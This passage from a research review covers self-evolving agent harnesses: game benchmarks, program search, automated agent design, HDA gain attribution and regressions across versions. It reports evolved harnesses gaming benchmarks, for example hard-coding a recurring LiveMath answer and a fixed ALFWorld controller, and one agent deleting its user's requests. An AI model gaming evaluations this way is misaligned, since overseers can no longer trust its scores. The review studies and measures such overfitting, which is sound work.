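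The game tr87 shows how the tools helped. The player has to match small symbols, and two symbols match if one is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other. When GPT-5.6 Terra could only keep notes, it misread the 5-by-5 symbols as 7 by 7 and couldn't compare them reliably. It therefore tried one combination after another and spent 1,320 actions on the second level without solving it. Its notes were a long list of failed combinations. With full editing, it wrote a short program that reads the exact pixels of each symbol and checks all eight rotations and reflections. It solved the second level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256.

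In another game, lp85, the tools saved actions on levels that the agent could already solve. The player rotates rings of tiles until each special tile reaches its target, and people need 388 actions to finish all eight levels. Opus 4.8 finished them all either way, but full editing reduced the actions it needed from 271 with notes alone to 104, because it wrote a program to search for the shortest solution.

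The 80% result is less general than it looks because the fixed version of VISTA was a hand-built harness with a useful part removed. Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 with VISTA as its developers built it and 77.5 with full editing, a gain of about 31%. For GPT-5.6 Terra the gain was 47%.

The 2,000-action budget also covered only actions in the game, so writing and running tools didn't count towards it. Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them 132 times, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 20 and ran them 197 times. The benchmark's own rules don't count thinking, so the comparison is fair by those rules, but it doesn't match the two sides on tokens or money.

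More importantly, the agents adapted to each game separately, starting from the original harness every time. Nobody tested whether the tools from one game helped in another, and a program that compares rotated symbols would be useless in most of the other games. As with the navigation programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a maze, adapting to a single game is closer to a fixed agent doing a long task well than to self-improvement.

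A stronger model can also close the gap. VISTA's developers report that Claude Opus 5, using only the ordinary notes, got perfect scores on all 25 public games.

### EdgeBench, and why games might be different

In the EdgeBench experiments, the agent spent 12 hours writing and improving a program that plays a game, such as NetHack or the theme-park simulator OpenRCT2. It could submit the program for a score during that time. One agent kept its harness fixed, while the other had a proposer that revisited the harness after every three submissions or two hours. Time spent on these edits counted towards the 12 hours. The starting harnesses were Claude Code and Codex.

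Harness editing raised the average best score over five games from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, and it scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons. The advantage is less certain than on ARC-AGI-3 because there were only five games with two runs each. With GPT-5.4, the advantage also took time to appear. The agent with the fixed harness led by about 8 points on average after two hours, and the two were roughly level after four hours.

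Wang and colleagues give three reasons why editing the harness helped in games but not on Terminal-Bench. First, the games leave more room for improvement, since even Opus 4.8 got less than half the available score with a fixed harness. Second, the games have unfamiliar rules, so knowledge from training helps less and a tool made for the game can help a lot. Third, the games give detailed feedback throughout, whereas a Terminal-Bench task ends with a pass or a fail.

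These reasons are plausible, and the case of the misread symbols supports the second one. But the researchers chose both sets of games because they had all three properties, and no experiment varied one property while keeping the others the same. The results do show that the benefit of per-task editing depends on the setting. It was slightly worse than sequential refinement on Terminal-Bench with test results, but clearly better in the games.

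Nobody has yet run the corresponding experiment for a shared harness, in which an agent would evolve one harness on some games and then use it to play new games.

### Program search at equal cost

A larger group of matched comparisons comes from program search, where a model repeatedly rewrites a program that solves one fixed problem, such as fitting circles into a square. Gideoni and colleagues compared such searches with two simple methods. Random sampling uses the model to generate many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, then shows the model a random selection of programs that ran successfully and generates another batch. Neither method uses scores to decide which programs the model sees.

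On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and random sampling on four. On ten optimisation problems with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Sequential sampling also beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten contests with 24 hours for each. Because the experiments were expensive, ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem, so individual wins and losses could easily change.

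How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, every method improved the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, a change none of the methods had produced. Every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

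Search methods that generate the same number of programs can use different numbers of tokens. In an evolutionary search, the model has to read the program it is editing and some of the earlier ones, and these get longer as the search goes on. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured token use in 600 saved runs of three search methods on five problems, all with GPT-5 mini. A new program took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens in an evolutionary search, compared with between 4,000 and 6,000 for an independent sample. A comparison with equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolutionary search nearly six times the token budget on average.

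They repeated the comparison with the same number of tokens for each side, after removing programs that exploited faults in the scoring. Evolution's lead over independent sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and problem, including one where it was slightly behind. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points to be placed in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle.

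Correcting for tokens reduced evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. Before the correction, when both sides had produced equal numbers of programs, the lead was already 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations. Independent sampling gained little from the larger budget because it had nearly stopped improving. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, and Oved and colleagues say that its true lead may be larger.

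A small percentage can also be a large difference on some problems. For packing 26 circles into a square, the best earlier result was 2.635, and researchers treated 2.636 as an advance. A 4% lead on that problem means roughly 2.63 against 2.53, far more than the difference between competing systems. The lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the five problems, it averaged 30%. The number of runs each method gets matters too. In Oved and colleagues' other study, on a problem about sending data between cloud regions, a method called EvoX was the worst of three with one run each and the best when each could keep the best of 40 runs.

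Independent sampling may do well partly because evolutionary searches build on few of their own edits. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 searches of 100 steps each. Typically, only six edits led from the first program to the best one in mathematics, and four in competitive programming. The rest of the budget went into branches that did not lead to the best program. About 30% of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

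### A case where evolution wins

Evolution did clearly better in a study of mobile networks. A 5G transmitter shares its radio capacity among several services, and a controller has to adjust the shares as signals fade and recover. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write these controllers as short Python programs. Each search had a budget of 64 programs, and the researchers ran each method ten times. They tested the winning programs on 200 simulated signal patterns that the searches had not used.

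Repeated prompting scored 16.3% and evolution scored 32.1% on a scale where 0% is the performance of a simple rule with fixed thresholds and 100% is that of a controller that knows the true state of every signal. The gap is about two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but that is unlikely. In a simpler version of the problem with two services, evolution found a program that beat a fixed division of capacity, while none of 144 programs from direct prompting did.

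Both methods got the same number of proposals, but evolution probably used more tokens here too, because its prompts included an earlier program and a report on how it had performed. But repeated prompting had improved little after its first few programs, so more attempts might not have closed the gap. The model's first ideas seem to be poor on this problem, and the score report seems to help repair them, much as in the games.

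Even so, a rule written by a person scored 58.9%, well above evolution from scratch. Starting evolution from that rule raised the score to 64.9%. The researchers read one of the weaker evolved controllers and found that it overestimated the transmission rate by a factor of five. Correcting a single number raised its worst score on the search patterns from 0.32 to 0.73, higher than the average result of any of the searches.

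Program search provides only indirect evidence about agents that modify themselves. The evolved program solves one problem and does not help write the next version, so its improvements can't make later edits better. Scoring is also easier, because a circle packing has an exact score, while an agent's score varies from run to run. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about compounding gains, but they do show how often repeated sampling can match a more complicated search.

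### Searches that design agents

Searches over agent designs are closer to the question, because each candidate is an agent. One of the best-known systems is ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems). Its designer, a model that stays fixed throughout, writes an agent as a short program of calls to a language model, tests it on a set of questions, adds it to an archive and writes another.

In their AIME experiment, Gideoni and colleagues compared ADAS and ShinkaEvolve with random sampling, in which the designer wrote 50 agents without seeing any earlier ones. ADAS could test up to 90 designs and ShinkaEvolve tested about 60. GPT-4.1 nano answered the questions in every case. On the 2025 problems, the agents from all three methods did worse than a hand-written majority vote.

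The researchers scored each winner ten times to reduce noise and found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from random sampling. In a comparison of single runs, ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of winning. They then kept random sampling but improved the selection by giving every design a short test and the best fifth a second, longer one. This more careful testing found an agent about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, a larger improvement than the more elaborate search had given.

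El and colleagues tested whether an ADAS-style designer learns from its earlier designs at all. They compared three versions of it, each with the same number of designs:

| What the designer sees | Average score on four held-out sets |
|---|---|
| All earlier designs, as in ADAS | 52.2% |
| Only the seven hand-written agents it started with | 55.9% |
| The seven best agents so far | 55.2% |

The best hand-written agent averaged 49.0%, so automatic design helped. But a designer that worked without its earlier designs did better than one given all of them, and about as well as one given only the best. Most of the gap between the first two came from a set of multilingual mathematics questions, where the designer without earlier designs scored 51.8% and the one given all of them scored 41.2%. Each version was run three times, so the small difference between the last two rows is not meaningful.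 These searches evidently gained from producing many designs and choosing among them, and building on earlier designs added little.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) retested six systems that automatically design teams of agents, comparing them with a majority vote over five answers from a single agent. The six included ADAS and AFlow, which searches for a sequence of model calls by trying branches of a tree and returning to the most promising ones. Across four models and four benchmarks, the vote usually did better, often for less than a tenth of what the automatic systems cost when their search was counted. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, where some of the automatic designs helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

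Jwalapuram and colleagues found that agents with different job titles in the automatic designs were doing the same work. Many designs amounted to majority voting, asking one question several times and combining the answers, but the search for them used far more resources. A good division of labour was still possible. On a set of artificial finance problems with clearly separate steps, a team of agents designed by the researchers beat the automatic designs with every model they reported except GPT-4o.

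## Tests on unseen tasks and breakdowns of the gain

Wang and colleagues' evolved harnesses did no better on average than the original on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. A held-out test can show that a gain has disappeared, but not what produced the gain. A harness may score higher because it works better, because it uses more computation, or because it exploits a quirk of the benchmark. In October 2026, Ding and colleagues published Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA), a method for estimating how much each of these contributes to a gain.

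### Splitting a gain into three parts

HDA scores the original harness H₀ and the evolved harness Ĥ, then adds two controls:

- The compute-matched baseline is the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness calls the model ten times as often, the original might attempt each task ten times and take a majority vote.
- The neutralised harness is a copy of the evolved one with its shortcuts disabled and everything else left in place. An analysis agent searches the code, prompts and traces for parts that exploit the benchmark, and disables each one with the smallest change it can.

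A human reviewer checks both controls. The three parts of the gain are then

$$O = S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})$$

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)$$

$$G = S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

O (overfitting) is the loss from disabling the shortcuts. T (test-time scaling) is the original harness's gain from extra computation. G is the total gain minus O and T.

In one experiment, Meta-Harness raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48 SWE-bench Verified tasks by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. The evolved harness warned the model whenever a repair added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more. The proposer had taken these limits from the search set, where successful repairs were short. With the warning disabled, the model solved 3 fewer tasks.

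The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original. To account for this, Ding and colleagues gave the original a third attempt at each task, on top of the two already counted in its score, and it solved 3 more tasks. They credit the other 7 tasks in the gain to edits such as a message telling the model when a command has changed no file.

| Part of the gain | Tasks | Points | Share |
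|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting (O) | 3 | 6.3 | 23% |
| Test-time scaling (T) | 3 | 6.3 | 23% |
| Residual (G) | 7 | 14.6 | 54% |

### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and test-time scaling for 14%, which leaves 32%. But the benchmarks differ so much that the overall average describes none of them well:

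| Benchmark | Combinations | O | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding many varied connections) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 combinations, so they largely determine the 54%.

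In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and this option is the right answer in all 21. Three evolution methods each found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that returns the option without calling the model. SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions, made it the default answer. AHE added a rule to the prompt, even though its executor, Claude Opus 4.8, could at least have tried to solve the problems.

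In ALFWorld, an agent has to find objects in simulated rooms and then clean, heat or move them. For a model with 0.8 billion parameters, Meta-Harness expanded the harness from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached 100% on the search set. The finished program never calls the model. It contains a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes, such as taking an object to the fridge to cool it.

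CREATE gives more credit for a larger number of distinct good answers. One evolved harness simply called the model 20 times per question with different prompts. When given the same amount of computation, the original harness recovered 49% of the gain with Claude Haiku 4.5. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, it outperformed the evolved harness.

### Why held-out tests can miss a shortcut

A held-out set reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. In LiveMath it still works, because the same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is correct every time. An agent that chose this option whenever it appeared and got every other question wrong would score 43%. The agent with the 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 60% overall, but it answered all 53 of those questions correctly and only 22 of the other 71 (31%).

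The ALFWorld controller solved 93.3% of the held-out games without calling the model. The researchers had deliberately excluded some kinds of task from the search set, including all those that require cooling an object, yet the controller had a recipe for cooling. That recipe probably came from the proposer, Opus 4.8, whose training data may have included the benchmark. Holding out tasks can't remove what the proposer learned in training, so a better test would change the simulator's wording or move objects to unusual places. Those changes would probably break a program that depends on fixed phrases and locations.

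Ding and colleagues tested in 16 Meta-Harness searches whether choosing the final harness by its validation score prevents overfitting. The proposer saw each candidate's total validation score but none of the validation tasks. Choosing by validation score instead of search score improved the held-out result in 10 searches and worsened it in 6. On average, it added 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, and slightly lowered the score on CREATE.

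Validation is worth using, but it can't expose a quirk that the validation set shares, as in LiveMath. It is also noisy when the set is small. With 24 SWE-bench tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 10 points, so chance can easily determine which harness scores highest.

### Why a large residual may not transfer

Outside ALFWorld, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the gain on the search set in 13 of 15 combinations, and less than half as large in 8. In 4 combinations, the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, and 2 of those 4 had a residual of 100%.

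The residual includes everything the other two parts miss, such as shortcuts the analysis agent fails to notice and luck in choosing the best candidate, so Ding and colleagues rightly call G an upper bound on generalisable improvement. Luck is a concern because the three SWE-bench results with a 100% residual were gains of only 4, 5 and 6 tasks out of 48. Ding and colleagues' bootstrap test counted all three as significant. Under the exact paired test described earlier, a gain of 4 or 5 tasks can't be significant, and a gain of 6 is significant only if the new harness loses no task. The held-out losses may also be partly luck, since that test had only 50 tasks.

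### Deciding what counts as a shortcut

HDA's weakest point is the judgement about which edits to disable. The LiveMath rule is an easy case because it chooses an answer regardless of the mathematics. The limit on repair size is harder to judge because experienced programmers also recommend small repairs, though a fixed limit of 12 lines would be wrong for many projects. If the reviewer had accepted the warning as ordinary advice, those 3 tasks would have moved into the residual, and the split would have been 0%, 23% and 77%.

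In ALFWorld, too, whether a table of object locations is overfitting depends on where people intend to use the agent. Knowing that tomatoes are often on a countertop is useful in real kitchens as well as in the simulator, and a table of locations would be good engineering for a robot in a warehouse whose layout never changes.

The share of the gain attributed to overfitting also depends on how a harness stores its knowledge. Meta-Harness and SkillOpt gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model similar recipes and location tips for ALFWorld, but HDA attributed 93% of Meta-Harness's gain to overfitting and only 44% of SkillOpt's. This may be partly because disabling a recipe in a program can also stop code that relies on it, while a model that loses a written tip can still work out what to do.

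Ding and colleagues call O a lower bound because the agent may miss some shortcuts. O is a lower bound only if everything the agent disables is a shortcut. Having several reviewers judge the same harnesses independently would show how much the percentages depend on the reviewer.

### Gains from finishing more often

Some gains carry over to unseen tasks. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, tested this on DeepPlanning, where an agent plans multi-day trips and a program scores the plans. They ran an AHE-style loop on 48 tasks, with Kimi K3 proposing edits for two smaller Qwen models. On 72 held-out tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.164 to 0.297, and the 9-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.323 to 0.442.

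A run that delivers no plan scores zero. The score is therefore the share of runs that deliver a plan, r, times the average score of the delivered plans, q. A change in the score has two parts:

$$\Delta S = q\,\Delta r + r'\,\Delta q$$

where r′ is the new delivery rate. For the smaller model, delivery on held-out tasks rose from 55% to 90%, while the average delivered plan improved only from about 0.30 to 0.33. Finishing more often therefore accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.133 gain. The larger model already delivered a plan 97% of the time. Nearly all of its gain came from better plans, whose average score rose from about 0.33 to 0.45. It also got stuck in loops less often.

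The most useful edits gave the models lessons from earlier runs or new tools. Removing the file of lessons lowered the smaller model's score on held-out tasks by 0.120 and the larger model's by 0.076, and removing three new tools lowered the smaller model's score by 0.090. Most of the rules that blocked actions or forced checks made no measurable difference.

The "ceiling" in the title refers to runs that finish without procedural problems but produce a poor plan. These rose from 10% to 28% of the smaller model's runs on the search tasks, because many runs that used to get stuck now ended in a poor plan. The larger model's share stayed at about 25%. The proposer never received a summary of which scoring checks the plans had failed, so another loop with better feedback might do more.

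Tian and colleagues did not compare the loop with repeated attempts on the same budget. An obvious fixed alternative for the smaller model is to restart once any run that ends without a plan. If restarts succeeded as often as first attempts, the share of runs that deliver a plan would rise from 55% to about 80%. The score would rise to about 0.24, an improvement more than half as large as the evolved harness's. This estimate is optimistic because tasks that fail once are probably harder, but restarting requires no search and no hidden tests.

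Weight training could preserve much of the gain. Each model was trained on its own best runs with the evolved harness, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Back in the original harness, the trained models scored 0.126 and 0.131 higher on held-out tasks than the untrained ones. For the smaller model, combining training with the evolved harness raised the score to 0.379. For the larger one, using both was no better than using either alone. Training the larger model on the same runs with the answers shuffled lowered its score by 0.227, so the improvement came from the content of the runs.

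The same loop also raised the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a smaller set of website tasks, from 25.6% to 34.4% on 117 unseen tasks. Again the agent finished more often (77% of runs, up from 49%), but its finished answers were no more accurate. On the search tasks, most of the gain came from one edit that kept the last two web pages in view instead of one. Weight training added no measurable gain on these tasks, and the trained model still needed the second page.

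### One harness for several benchmarks

A harness that has to work on several benchmarks can't rely on the quirks of one. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), each of four models edited the harness it was running in. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, covering software, command-line work, office documents, banking support and a simulated personal assistant, then read the records and edited its code. The program kept the new version if it ran, without checking that it scored higher.

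The starting harness had 49 lines. The table gives average success rates on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks, with Codex or Claude Code as the hand-built harness:

| Model | Start | Evolved | Hand-built | Evolved minus start (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% | +4.9 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
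| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average of three separate searches, whose final scores were within a point of one another. It supports the modest claim that a capable model can start from almost nothing and produce a harness about as good as the one its developer built.

Xu also tested Sol's evolved harness on five benchmarks not used in the search. The average score rose by 12.5 points, nearly all of it from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a large collection of documents. The score on that benchmark rose from 34% to 90%, compared with 93% for Codex. The starting harness passed every command's full output to the model, and on 65 tasks the output was too long for the model to accept, which ended the run. The evolved harness shortened long outputs and answered 57 of those 65 tasks correctly. On the other four benchmarks,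 the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell because the model misdiagnosed its own failures. It had added code that deletes old messages when the history gets long. The deleted messages included information it needed, so its runs became longer. Luna attributed the longer runs to repeated useless attempts, and over three more rounds it cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In tasks that involved talking to a user, it deleted the user's requests and kept working until time ran out.

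Even a good evolved harness can get worse. When Xu continued Sol's search on a new benchmark, one new rule made a whole category of the personal-assistant tasks impossible. Xu had mixed in old tasks as a safeguard, but none came from that category.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to write useful harness updates from its ability to benefit from them. Codex raised Luna's score by 8.3 points, so Luna can clearly benefit from a better harness, and its problem lay in writing the updates. By contrast, three small models in Tian and colleagues' experiments didn't improve measurably even though Kimi K3, a much stronger model, wrote their updates. The plans they delivered before the updates averaged only 0.13 to 0.17, so finishing more often added little to their scores.

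### Tasks recovered and tasks lost

An edit that helps with some tasks can hurt others, and a stronger starting agent has more to lose. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, a different team from the one behind Live-SWE-agent, express this as

$$\Delta = (1 - p_0)\,r - p_0\,q$$

Here p₀ is the original success rate, r is the share of failures that the new harness repairs, and q is the share of successes that it breaks. Suppose an edit repairs 30% of failures. For an agent that starts at 20%, this adds 24 points, so the success rate would rise even if the edit broke every task the agent used to solve. For an agent that starts at 73%, the repairs add only 8 points, and the success rate falls if the edit breaks more than about 11% of successes. This is another reason why the largest gains have come from weak starting agents.

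The TransHarness system is designed to break fewer tasks. A model compares a successful and a failed run on the same task and writes a rule that pairs a trigger with a question for the agent to consider when the trigger fires. One early rule required the agent to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing model limited it to failures caused by the current change, so that the agent wouldn't rewrite unrelated code. The system then replays each rule on recorded runs and rejects any that would fire almost everywhere.

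The researchers gathered runs on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested the resulting harnesses on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks from other projects. All the methods below started from mini-SWE-agent with the same DeepSeek model. Each harness ran three times, for 339 attempts:

| Method | Score | Recovered | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 73.2% | – | – | – |
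| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 11.5 | 11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

Self-Harness, which edits a harness to correct recurring weaknesses, gained 13.3 points from 45 new successes and lost 13.0 points from 44 new failures. The net gain was only 0.3 points, even though about a quarter of the attempts had a different result.

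Some of those differences would have occurred even if the harness hadn't changed. If 40% of the tasks each had a 50% chance of being solved and the rest always had the same result, running the same harness twice would show about 10% of all tasks recovered and 10% lost. Running the original harness twice and comparing the results would show how much of each column is ordinary variation.

The comparison between methods is also not entirely fair. The Meta-Harness search tested only one candidate, while a normal search tests many. None of the RRSI candidates passed that method's acceptance rule, so Xia and colleagues tested the best of the rejected ones. The table is good evidence that gains and losses can nearly cancel, but it gives little support for ranking the methods.

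TransHarness's gain on DeepSWE has a 95% interval from −2.4 to 8.8 points, so that result alone could be due to chance. But TransHarness raised the score in all 12 cases tested (three models, each in two harnesses and on two benchmarks), by 1.1 to 7.9 points. Even though the cases share tasks, chance alone would rarely produce 12 gains out of 12. Several of the starting harnesses were also mature products, unlike the bare agents in most earlier studies.

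The score depended on the timing and wording of the rules. Giving the agent the same advice at the first opportunity, instead of waiting for the trigger, lowered the score to 72.6%, mainly because the agent lost more tasks. Telling it exactly what to correct, instead of asking it to check the evidence, lowered the score to 65.5%, well below the original harness.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

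An evolved harness can help an agent solve tasks it could never solve before, or succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first expansion and the second elicitation. To separate them, they ran each agent up to 128 times per task and compared pass@1 with pass@k. If evolution only makes existing successes more frequent, the gain should shrink as k grows.

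On LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges in a case, Meta-Harness mostly improved reliability on tasks the model could already solve. It raised the pass@1 of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, from 18.9% to 44.0%, well above the 28.0% of the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness. Tasks that both the original and evolved agents could solve contributed 21.0 of the 25.1 points gained. Pass@64 rose only from 53% to 56%, while the larger model reached 60%. Of the 100 tasks, the evolved agent solved 7 that the original agent could not and failed 4 that the original could solve.

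Elicitation is still useful, because someone who needs an answer on the first attempt gets a correct one more than twice as often. But it helps less with repeated self-improvement, where an agent learns from its own successes. Succeeding more often on familiar tasks mostly gives the agent examples of what it could already do, not examples of new kinds of task.

The same evolved harness transferred poorly to three new classification datasets, even with labelled examples from each. Its pass@64 was 6 to 11 points below the original harness's. The evolved code chose a prompt based on the number and length of the labels. For one dataset, Banking77, it chose a prompt that allows several answers, as LawBench requires, although each customer message in Banking77 has exactly one correct label. For example, the model gave two labels for a customer who needed a new card in the United States. A reviewer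 could easily have accepted the code for choosing prompts as a reasonable general rule.

The gain was smaller on hard questions. Kim and colleagues evolved a harness for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and then repeated the search with more hard questions. On the hard test questions, the second search raised pass@1 from 56.9% to 59.3%, but pass@128 stayed at 73.2% (30 of 41 questions). Pass@128 was 70.7% (29 questions) with the original harness and 78.0% (32 questions) with a 32-billion-parameter model in that harness, so the differences are very small. The extra training questions made success more frequent without increasing the number of questions the agent could solve.

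The clearest expansion came on tasks where the agent could gather more information. One HotpotQA question is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the article on George Litto in 128 attempts. The evolved harness used a name from the first search as its next query, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, evolved harnesses raised pass@128 from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, or four to six more tasks out of 63. The original harness also reached 92.1% when the same model was set to reason for longer.

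## Regressions and forgetting across versions

An agent that keeps editing itself can break things that used to work. A regression is a task that an earlier version solved and a later version fails. Forgetting is a broader loss, in which the agent gets much worse at one kind of task after evolving on another. Gains on other tasks can offset both in the total score. Self-Harness, for example, gained 13.3 points on DeepSWE and lost 13.0, for a net gain of 0.3.

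### How small losses add up

Suppose each update breaks 2% of the tasks that the agent still solves, and no later update repairs them. The share of its original successes that survives ten updates is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

An agent that could solve 50 tasks at the start would lose about one per update, which is easy to overlook, and would still solve 41 of them at the end.

An agent's overall score can rise even as updates break tasks it used to solve. Suppose an agent starts by solving 50 tasks in 100, and each update breaks 2% of the tasks it currently solves and repairs 5% of those it currently fails, including some that earlier updates broke. After ten updates it solves about 61. Its developers see a gain of 11 tasks, but the agent has gained about 18 and lost about 7 of the original 50, so a user who depended on those 7 would find the new version worse.

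Some abilities have no test at all. If each update has a 5% chance of damaging one of them, the chance of at least one such loss in 20 updates is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The damaged ability could be reading an unusual file format or refusing a dangerous request. The search would not reveal the loss, because its tasks don't test that ability.

Both calculations assume that every update carries the same risk, but in practice many updates do no harm and a few break nearly everything.

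### Evolving on a second kind of task

Most studies evolve a harness on one kind of task. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when the harness then evolves on another. They used three kinds of software task:

- Bug fixing: 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.
- Test writing: 50 tasks from SWT-Bench, where the agent writes a test that fails on the faulty code and passes once someone has repaired it.
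- Feature writing: 30 tasks from FeatureBench, where the agent adds a new function to an existing project.

The researchers tested all six ordered pairs of three kinds of task. For each pair, they evolved mini-SWE-agent on the first kind, took the best version, and evolved it for five more rounds on the second. They did this with both AHE and Meta-Harness, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as executor and proposer throughout.

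The first stage went well. Bug fixing rose from 82% to 96% with AHE and 94% with Meta-Harness, and test writing rose from 82% to 100% with both. Then the agents lost much of what they had gained. These are five of the twelve results:

| First task, then second | Method | First task before the second stage | First task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, then features | AHE | 96% | about 68% |
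| Bug fixing, then features | Meta-Harness | 94% | 32% |
| Bug fixing, then tests | AHE | 96% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, then tests | Meta-Harness | 94% | about 2% |
| Test writing, then features | Meta-Harness | 100% | 62% |

Every figure in the last column is below 82%, the score of the original harness on both bug fixing and test writing. The agents had lost their gains and become worse at fixing bugs than the 100-line agent that had never evolved.

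### A check that blocks correct work

The model's weights never changed in these experiments, so it could still fix bugs, but the harness prevented it from submitting the repair.

On the test-writing benchmark, an agent should change only test files, so the proposer added a check that rejects any submission that touches other files. This check suits test writing, but a bug fix has to change the source code. On the Django username bug, the executor could find and correct the faulty pattern, but the harness would reject the fix. When evolution ran in the other direction, from tests to bugs, the proposer reversed the check to require source code changes.

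Zhao and colleagues went through the tasks that had passed before the second stage and failed after it. They attributed 87.1% of these failures to such checks and reminders, 8.2% to changes in the prescribed order of work, and 0.6% to new limits on time or steps. The rest had no clear cause. To measure the effect of each kind of edit on its own, they added one at a time to AHE's best bug-fixing harness:

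| Edit added | Bugs fixed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 246 seconds |
| Check that allows only test files | 0% | 416 seconds |
| Procedure for writing features | 66% | 822 seconds |
| Time and step reminders | 96% | 440 seconds |

The feature-writing procedure also blocked network commands such as `pip` and `git`, which cut the agent off from outside packages and code. The procedure made the agent explore much more than a bug fix requires, and the average task took more than three times as long. The time and step reminders did not lower the score but nearly doubled the time, so success rates alone would not have shown the slowdown.

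The samples are small, but chance can't explain the largest losses, such as Meta-Harness's fall from 94% to 32%, a net loss of 31 tasks. Smaller differences are less reliable. On the 30 feature tasks, a gain of 10 points is only three tasks. The search also used the same tasks as the scoring, and AHE's 96% was the best of ten versions, so that starting point is probably a few points too high.

It is harder to say how often this would happen elsewhere, because the researchers report one result for each order and method, and another search might never produce such a strict check. The 87.1% figure also depends on the choice of tasks. Orders that combine test writing with bug fixing, which require opposite kinds of submission, produced a large share of the failures. Losses were generally smaller between bug fixing and feature writing, which both require source code.

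### Would separate harnesses avoid the loss?

The obvious remedy is to keep a separate harness for each kind of task. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If developers had frozen Meta-Harness's bug-fixing version, it would still score 94% on these bugs. Something then has to send each task to the right harness. If a fraction e of the bugs goes to the test-writing harness, where the success rate is about 2%, the overall score is

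$$94 - 92e$$

If 5% of bugs are misdirected, the score is about 89%. It stays above the original harness's 82% as long as fewer than 13% are misdirected. A person or a model could probably sort bug reports from requests for tests with a lower error rate than that.

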